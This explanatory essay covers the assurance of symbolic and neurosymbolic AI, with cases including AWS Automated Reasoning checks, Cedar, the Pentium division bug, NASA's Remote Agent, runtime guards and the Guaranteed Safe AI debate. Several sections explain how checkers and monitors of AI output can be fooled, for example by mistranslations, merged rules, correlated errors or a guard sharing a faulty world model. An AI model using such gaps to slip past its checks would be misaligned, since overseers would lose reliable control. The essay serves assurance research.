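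*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more malfunctions from several healthcare organisations. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that doctors needed. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included some that don't carry the drug to the whole body. For example, if the list includes eye drops, a rule meant for drugs in the bloodstream will also apply to the drops.

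False alerts can be very common. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that most overrides were reasonable. Some alerts were false because the rules ignored facts about the patient, such as the QTc value, a measurement of heart rhythm. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* reports that 56.0% of critical alerts and 75.8% of noncritical ones at another hospital were irrelevant from a pharmacist's point of view, most often because the system performed poorly, and that some of its rules needed refining.

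The rule "Do not combine these two drugs" has unwritten exceptions, like McCarthy's rule about the rowing boat. The studies show that hospitals still have trouble keeping rules accurate thirty years after the decline of expert systems, but they don't show how often the faults harmed patients.

### One question through Amazon's checks

A neurosymbolic system joins machine-learned components to symbolic reasoning. In one common design, a language model translates ordinary text into logic and a solver does the deduction. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's written policy.

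AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process with an example about parental leave. A company uploads its staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. One rule is that full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave. An employee tells the company's chatbot that she is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot says she is eligible.

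1. Several language models translate the conversation into logic. The premises are that she is full-time and that her tenure is 18 months. The claim is that she is eligible.
2. An SMT solver checks the claim against the rule. Both conditions hold, so the claim follows, and the service returns VALID.

AWS describes the second step as mathematically sound but acknowledges that the first may contain errors. By its definitions, small changes to the example would produce other results:

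| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The employee is part-time. | SATISFIABLE: the claim could be true or false |
| Another rule denies leave to anyone on probation, and she is on probation. | IMPOSSIBLE: the premises and rules contradict each other |
| The models disagree about what she means. | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| The chatbot's answer contains hundreds of connected claims. | TOO_COMPLEX |

The rule states who is eligible for leave but not who is ineligible, so it doesn't cover the part-time employee. A program that used the closed-world assumption would conclude that she can't take leave. Amazon's service reports that the rules don't settle the question and gives one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

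The service also handles conflicts better than many engines of the 1980s did. Those engines might have given the employee on probation a single answer that depended on the order of the rules, whereas the service returns IMPOSSIBLE and lists the rules involved. Customers can still create conflicts by accident. For example, AWS warns against a customer-type variable whose only values are "veteran" and "teacher", because a question from someone who is both produces a contradiction.

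Mistranslation is harder to detect. The service gives each translation a confidence score, the share of models that produced an equivalent one, and the customer chooses the minimum score to accept. But the models can agree on a mistake. Suppose a company describes the tenure variable only as "How long the employee has worked", which AWS gives as an example of a vague description. If someone writes that she has worked for ten years and joined the company in June, every model might enter 120 months. The confidence score would be 1.0 and the result VALID, even though she isn't eligible for leave yet.

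AWS calls the descriptions of variables the most important factor in translation accuracy. The rule is written in exact logic, but the English descriptions of its variables affect what it means in use.

Translating text into logic can also drop a premise. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might return VALID. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, so AWS tells customers to treat untranslated text as a warning.

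The TOO_COMPLEX result shows that today's systems can also leave a search unfinished. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the service returns it when the input contains more than it can process within its time limits. AWS also lists policies with too many interacting rules as a frequent cause. The result is accurate, but the service never blocks an answer itself, so the customer's program has to decide what to do. A program that blocks only INVALID answers will let through every answer that was too complex to check. It would be treating an unfinished check as a pass, like the car that turns because its inference engine has not yet derived a hazard.

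Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the service exceeds 99% soundness on their benchmarks and almost never calls an invalid claim valid. They developed the service, and independent tests of it are hard to find. Their "soundness" is a percentage measured for the whole system, including the translation, whereas in logic a system is either sound or not. A system that is 99% sound in their sense can still make about one error in a hundred cases. That may be good enough for a question about leave, but it is far more than one in a million.

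### How often translations change the meaning

A wrong translation can produce the right answer, so checking answers is a poor way to check translations. Suppose the handbook grants leave after "at least 12 months" of service, but the formal rule requires "more than 12 months". Both give the same result for an employee with 18 months' service. They differ only for an employee with exactly 12 months.

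A solver can find this difference if it has a correct version, C, to compare with the translation, T. It checks whether "T and not C" or "C and not T" can be true. If neither can, the two versions are equivalent. Here a tenure of 12 months makes "C and not T" true, so they differ.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, applied this test to 950 translations by language models. All ran without error and gave the same verdict as the reference version, but 260, or 27%, were not equivalent to it. The test set leaves out translations that would not run or that the solver could not settle, so 27% is not a general failure rate. A translation may also differ from the reference because the English had two reasonable meanings. Even so, the result shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct translation.

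In normal use there is no correct translation to compare with, because a company that had one would not need another. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a language model to judge a translation using only the English and the formula. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, the model scored the faithful one higher about 96% of the time. A vote among five translations, which resembles Amazon's use of several models, reached about 86%. Several of the researchers work for Amazon, so this is not an independent test of Amazon's approach, although the result is unfavorable to it.

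Another method is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and ask a solver whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, apply it to laws such as the Texas Transportation Code and treat agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful. But if the first translation turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the English version of the formula will also have "more than", and so will the second formula, so the two will agree and the check will miss the error. Singh and colleagues found that a round-trip check picked out the faithful translation only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They measured this on a different set of translations from the one they used for the vote.

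Disagreement between translations is more informative than agreement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver to test whether different translations of a requirement are equivalent. If they keep differing, the English probably has more than one reasonable meaning, and the solver can supply a case where the translations give different results. A person can then decide which meaning was intended. The system also looks for contradictions and for requirements whose conditions can never arise, much as the rule checkers of the 1980s did. In a published specification for hemodialysis, it flagged two of 64 requirements as redundant.

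### Proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of a correct proof of the wrong statement, because people can compare the formal statement with the original problem. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a correct Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, left out an important condition in two of them. The formal statement was a faithful translation of the English version without the condition, so the error was already in the English. That version is much easier, and the harder question remained open.

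Such errors also distort measurements of what AI systems can do. *Position* (2026) cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and attributes the result to checking by Lean's kernel. But the kernel checks each proof only against the formal version of the problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found discrepancies between the formal version and the original in more than half of the problems, and some of the formal versions were simpler.

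Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole task, in which a system reads a problem in English, translates it into Lean and proves it. Other researchers had reported accuracies of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. If the two steps failed independently, the combined accuracy would be about 67%, but the best combination reached only about 36%. Ospanov and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the faulty problems. Accuracy figures for separate parts of a neurosymbolic system can therefore be misleading about how accurate the whole system is.

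### Correct within a scope

Alglave and Cousot call a symbolic component correct within its scope if every answer it returns follows from its premises under the system's rules. This definition separates what the component can guarantee from what its designers have to justify. A timeout or failure counts as no answer, so it can't violate the condition. A component that never answered would be correct by this definition, so correctness doesn't establish that a system is useful or fast enough.

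The rules the system uses may also be a simplified version of the real ones. Alglave and Cousot distinguish two kinds of simplification. Designers can leave out rules, such as the rules for first passports in an app that only renews them. This can lose conclusions but never adds false ones. Designers can also merge statements that the system stores as one, and this is more dangerous. Suppose the passport app has these rules:

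- If the app has received a picture, then the picture is a candidate.
- If the app has checked a picture, then the picture is usable.

If the app gives candidates and checked pictures the same status, "picture present", its rules treat every picture it receives as present and every present picture as usable, even if nobody has checked it. The reasoning component still meets the definition, because its conclusion follows from the merged rules. Alglave and Cousot prove that a merge is safe if, whatever the starting facts, it adds no new kinds of conclusion, and they give a test for this when the rules and facts are finite.

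An answer can also go out of date. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an AI agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the successful check, but that check applies to the earlier draft. Alglave and Cousot therefore require a system to confirm that its evidence is current and that it has permission before it acts on an answer. Amazon's service has a similar problem because a VALID result depends on which version of the policy the customer deployed. If the company changes its leave policy but not the deployed rules, the solver will keep giving correct answers about the old policy.

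Engineers can use the definition to identify what they need to argue in an assurance case, but they still have to make the argument themselves. The designers have to supply the rules about the world and the meaning of each message, and Alglave and Cousot state that their framework does not verify either.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning lets more people use symbolic methods. Translating a staff handbook into logic once required a specialist, but Amazon's service drafts the rules and links each one to the sentences that support it. A personnel manager can compare each rule with those sentences without learning logic. This addresses an old weakness of expert systems, whose rules often had no written source to check them against.

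A language model can also help with deduction. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that suggest steps in a proof about a program. A conventional verifier checks every suggestion, so a bad one only wastes time. *Position* argues for the same division of labour. Another language model doing the checking would sometimes accept wrong answers, and *Position* considers even strong models too unreliable for a limit of one violation in a hundred.

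This protection covers only what the checker checks. A model that suggests steps in a proof can't add a false premise, but one that translates questions into logic supplies premises every time someone uses the system. *Neuro-Formal Verification* accepts this limit and does not claim to verify programs from end to end, since nobody has formally established that all of the translations and the description of the environment are correct. An expert system's developers could at least review its rules before release, but nobody can review a language model's translation of a question before an employee asks it.

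Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore right that the challenge remains largely unchanged for premises, and neurosymbolic systems add a new source of false ones. Their statement understates the progress on conflicts and unfinished searches. Rule bases still contain conflicts and solvers still run out of time, but a well-designed service now reports both instead of returning an answer that looks normal.

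Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think that using symbolic deduction to check a language model's output can provide "limited assurance", because two very different systems are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to 5% of questions. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten, users will see wrong answers to only 0.5% of questions. But if the checker's language model misunderstands the same questions as the chatbot, it may accept most of the wrong answers, and users will see nearly the full 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the benefit is difficult to demonstrate in any particular case. To claim the lower figure, a company would have to measure how often its checker accepts its own chatbot's mistakes, which it can't do with a benchmark of other people's questions.

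## When can a symbolic system be assured?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, write that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby treat AI components as black boxes, which is fair for neural networks. But people can read a symbolic system's rules and look up how its engine applies them, so by this standard some symbolic systems should be as easy to assure as flight software.

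The best candidates for assurance are systems that reason about something people designed, in a language that limits how long the reasoning can take. Engineers may have an accurate mathematical model of a machine, for example. In 1988 Rushby proposed using such a model to test a program that diagnoses faults in electrical circuits. A tester puts a fault into the model, calculates the symptoms, gives them to the program and compares its diagnosis with the known fault. A computer can repeat this for thousands of faults without experts having to judge the answers. The test misses any fault that the model can't represent, but it measures how often the program is right far better than MYCIN's ten cases could.

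### Arithmetic on a chip

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong. The fault cost the company $475 million. Nobody could test every division, because two 64-bit numbers can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years.

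A proof can cover all these cases by following the method of division. The Pentium worked out a quotient one digit at a time, much as people do on paper, but in base 4. At each step it had a remainder P and the divisor D, used a table to choose a digit q from −2 to 2, and calculated

next remainder = 4P − qD.

The method works if the remainder P always stays between −2D/3 and 2D/3. Suppose P is at the upper limit, so that 4P is 8D/3. The correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is 8D/3 − 2D = 2D/3, still within the limit. Five table entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. With 0, the next remainder is 8D/3, four times the limit, and no later digits can make up the difference. A theorem prover can find the fault by checking whether every entry keeps the remainder within its limits for one step. If every entry does, the remainder stays within them for any number of steps.

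Intel later relied on proof and dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the part of a processor that executes its basic instructions, as Roope Kaivola and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009). The verification took about twenty person-years.

The premises of such proofs are unusually secure. The international standard for this arithmetic, IEEE 754, defines the correct quotient as the exact quotient rounded by a stated rule. This definition is a convention, so it cannot turn out to be false. The description of the circuit is also reliable, because Intel makes the chip from it. The proof also assumes that the transistors behave as described. A manufacturing defect or a stray particle can make that assumption false, but engineers have decades of measurements on transistors and can test each chip for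 defects.

The engineers also control how long the proofs take, and they run them before anyone uses the chip. The numbers have a fixed length, so there are finitely many cases, and a proof that takes too long can often be split, as with the single step of division.

Writing out premises for a prover can also expose bad ones. When Rushby's group verified a well-known algorithm for synchronising clocks, they found major flaws in the proof that a journal had published.

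### Access rules at Amazon

People can also design the rules themselves to be easy to analyse. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon Web Services language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Each rule either permits or forbids something. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

This convention deals with both classic faults of rule bases, conflicts and gaps. In Cutler and colleagues' example, an application for shared to-do lists, one rule permits any user to create a list and another forbids interns from creating one. The rules conflict when an intern tries to create a list, and Cedar denies the request whatever order the rules are in. Cedar also denies any request that no rule covers.

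The convention suits access control because wrongly refusing a request is usually safer than wrongly granting one. The rules about blood thinners have no safe default, since withholding the drug can kill a patient with a clot and giving it can kill a patient with a bleeding ulcer. Even in access control, a refusal does harm if it keeps a doctor from seeing an unconscious patient's allergies.

As with other business rules, the premises are mostly secure because the company sets its own policy. A solver can help the company check that the written rules match what it decided. Suppose a programmer replaces the two rules about lists, which also let every user see their own lists, with a single rule: "Any user who is not an intern may create lists and see their own lists." Cedar's tools translate the old and new versions into logic and use a solver to search for a request that one allows and the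 other refuses. The solver finds that an intern could see his own lists before the change but can't now. It can't determine which version is better or whether the personnel records correctly identify the interns.

Cedar's designers kept the language small so that the solver always finishes. It has no general loops, and rules can multiply a number only by a constant. They also had to deal with groups inside other groups. If Team A belongs to Team B, then B can't belong to A, but the usual way to state this is "for all teams", which could keep the solver from finishing. Cedar's translator makes the statement only for the teams that a rule refers to. For a rule that asks whether A belongs to B and B belongs to A, the solver reasons as follows:

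1. A belongs to B, so A also belongs to every team that B belongs to.
2. B belongs to A, so by step 1, A belongs to itself.
3. No team belongs to itself, so the rule can never apply.

Cutler and colleagues' questions about three example applications took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve. Three applications is a small sample, and the solver is guaranteed to finish but not within a set time. A slow analysis never delays a user, though, because Cedar decides requests by evaluating the rules directly, without calling the solver, and most of its operations take constant time.

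The program that makes these decisions also has to be correct. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote Cedar twice, as a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean and as a product of about 15,700 lines in the programming language Rust. The team proved properties of the Lean model, such as that a "forbid" rule always wins, and in doing so found four bugs, one of which could have made the program that checks rules for errors run forever. They did not prove that the Rust product matches the model, so the guarantee for the deployed program depends on testing as well as proof. They run both versions on millions of random requests for six hours a day and compare the answers. These comparisons and related tests found another 21 bugs, including one in an outside package for reading internet addresses.

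The translation into logic needs checking too. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the translation can make an analysis unsound or incomplete without visible sign, and that tests alone rarely catch them. Her framework, written in Lean, lets developers build each new analysis with a proof that it is correct.

A careless mistake can still disable a Cedar rule, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error when evaluated. For example, if a "forbid" rule refers to a list's "pwner" instead of its "owner", a "permit" rule may let through a request that the "forbid" rule should have blocked. Cedar has a validator that catches such mistakes, but using it is optional.

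### A spacecraft that stopped responding

NASA's Remote Agent shows what can happen when formal analysis covers only part of a system. In May 1999 the software controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for a few days. A planner used a model of the spacecraft's parts and constraints to work out what the spacecraft should do, an executive carried out the plan, and a third program diagnosed faults.

Two years earlier, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had analysed part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker, which explores every state a model of a program can reach. They translated that part by hand from Lisp into SPIN's own language. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000) reports that they found five errors in how simultaneous tasks interacted, and that the developers agreed testing would not have found them.

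On 18 May 1999 Remote Agent failed to switch off the spacecraft's engine when it should have. Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for the other:

1. Task A checks whether anything new has happened, and finds nothing.
2. Before Task A goes to sleep, Task B sends the signal that should wake it.
3. Task A isn't asleep yet, so the signal has no effect.
4. Task A goes to sleep and waits for a signal that it has already missed, while Task B waits for Task A.

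The failure happens only if Task B sends its signal in the brief moment between the check and the sleep. The two tasks had thousands of chances to fail this way during the developers' ground tests, but never did.

The faulty code was in a part of the executive that the 1997 analysis had not covered. After the failure, a second team modelled the suspect code without knowing what the error was, and SPIN soon found it. The error had the same form as one of the five from 1997, so the programmers had made the same mistake in two places and corrected only one.

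This failure came from an error in ordinary code for coordinating tasks, much like the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified programs. It had little to do with symbolic reasoning, since the planner's premises were not at fault and no rules conflicted. It is a better argument for analysing the whole program than against symbolic AI. The spacecraft was never in serious danger, because controllers on Earth could stop Remote Agent and return to conventional software. The experiment later met all its goals.

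### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than assuring the program that produced it. Rushby used the term "minimum competency" for the limit on how badly a system may perform, and expected it to determine whether people would accept AI in critical applications. To meet this limit, SRI's aircraft-loading planner must keep the aircraft balanced, which a short program can check.

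Suppose an aircraft weighs 40 tonnes empty and must keep its centre of gravity within 1.5 metres of a fixed point. It carries two six-tonne vehicles, one 5 metres ahead of the point and the other 5 metres behind it, so it is perfectly balanced at take-off. The crew will drop both vehicles by parachute from a ramp 10 metres behind the point. The checker multiplies each weight by its distance behind the point, adds the results and divides by the total weight:

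| Stage | Calculation | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Rear vehicle reaches the ramp | (6 × 10 − 6 × 5) ÷ 52 | 0.6 m behind |
| Rear vehicle has gone | (−6 × 5) ÷ 46 | 0.7 m ahead |
| Front vehicle reaches the ramp | (6 × 10) ÷ 46 | 1.3 m behind |

This plan passes. If the crew moved both vehicles to the ramp together, the centre of gravity would be 2.3 metres (120 ÷ 52) behind the point, and the checker would reject the plan.

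The checker will stop a dangerous plan even if the planner is slow, badly written or full of conflicting rules. To assure the aircraft's balance, an engineer needs to validate only the weights, the distances and the limit, but these can still be wrong. If someone loads three tonnes of ammunition into a six-tonne vehicle without updating the list, the checker will approve a plan it should reject.

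Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to designs, schedules and computer code that AI systems produce. They note that a design may be so original that the checking tool can't handle it. For example, a simulator that assumes aircraft are symmetrical may not work on an asymmetrical one. For some outputs, such as a strategy for dealing with a real-world situation, there is no reliable check.

### Guards and what they can see

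A guard checks a running system's actions. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the knowledge a guard needs into a "local model" of what is currently around the system and a "domain model" of how those things behave. For a car, the local model contains the positions of other road users, and the domain model contains the physics of braking. Engineers can write and verify the domain model by conventional methods. The local model is harder to verify because a car usually builds it with machine learning.

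If the guard uses the same local model as the car, errors in that model will affect both. Bloomfield and Rushby write that it "does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". Suppose the perception system misses a motorcycle at a junction. The planner proposes a turn, and the guard checks it against a local model that contains no motorcycle. Every calculation is correct, so the guard approves the turn.

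One remedy is to give the guard its own simple sensors, like those for automatic emergency braking, but this protects against only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, few of which a car can avoid just by braking for whatever is in front of it. A guard can also intervene too readily, and the car then has to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger it.

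Engineers can also build a second, different perception system. As with a chatbot and its checker, this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that their failures are independent. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Few training sets would include anything like this, so two systems trained on different data might still fail together.

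Symbolic rules can serve as the second system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car on a motorway detects a bicycle that is really a picture on the back of a lorry, and a symbolic program rejects the detection because bicycles aren't allowed on motorways. But cyclists can break this ban, and a car programmed to assume they never do could hit one.

The most dependable remedy may be to change the system's environment to fit its model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track. The bus then doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, as long as a fence keeps them out.

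### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proof to make even very powerful AI systems safe. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands.

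A proof of this kind limits the chance of harm only if the world model holds, so the chance that the model is wrong has to be added to the limit. If a proof puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, the overall limit is only about 1%. The real risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that.

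The proposal therefore ranks world models by how much reason there is to trust them. Simulators that a neural network has learned from data and nobody can inspect rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A world model can also include several competing theories, so that the guarantee reflects scientific uncertainty. While the AI is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe mode if they disagree, though this helps only if the disagreement is detected before harm occurs.

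Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that such models will exist for the threats that matter most. Like Smith, he argues that a proof covers only a model of the world. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biology can provide, along with accurate data about the people exposed to the molecule. Dickson does not expect AI to fill that gap soon. He also points out that reading a proof about a physical machine is not enough to confirm it, because someone must also inspect the machine to check that it matches the description and has not been altered.

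Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative" in their main report, and give a more detailed objection in another paper. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that Guaranteed Safe AI covers three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. It leaves out the three that they consider the most difficult and most prone to failure, which are finding the hazards, validating that the requirements deal with them, and making the overall assurance case. (They allow that it may include these implicitly.)

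Their evidence comes from aviation. They write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements, even though the industry mostly uses reviews and tests and very little formal proof. Like Nancy Leveson, they blame requirements that engineers had not validated well enough. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger that a single sensor could fail.

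Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI, including Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, accept that any guarantee depends on the world model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. A bridge designer can't predict how every lorry will move but can set an upper limit on their total weight. The same approach works for an aircraft that must stay inside a certain area or a robot in a cage. It is much less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people or designs new organisms, because nobody knows how to set an upper limit on the harm it could cause. The reply is therefore strongest for engineered systems with well-understood physics, which engineers can often assure already with conventional methods.

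The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into testing the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple. The programme planned early applications in areas such as managing electricity networks, where people designed most of what the world model has to describe. In late 2025 the agency dropped its plan to fund a separate organisation for the machine-learning work because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly. It concentrated instead on tools for writing and checking formal models. Success in an electricity network would show that the method is practical but would not answer Dickson's objection about biology.

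### What safety standards accept

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. Its 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against using AI to correct faults at level 1, and lists it as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Developers can still use it at those levels, but they have to justify the choice. The same edition highly recommends formal proof at level 4. It therefore favours automated deduction for checking a design before the system runs, and discourages AI that decides how to respond to a fault while the system is running.

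The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning and leaves logic-based and knowledge-based systems for a later edition. A developer can still try to certify a symbolic program as ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. To use it, they need precise requirements to check the program against, which most expert systems of the 1980s never had.
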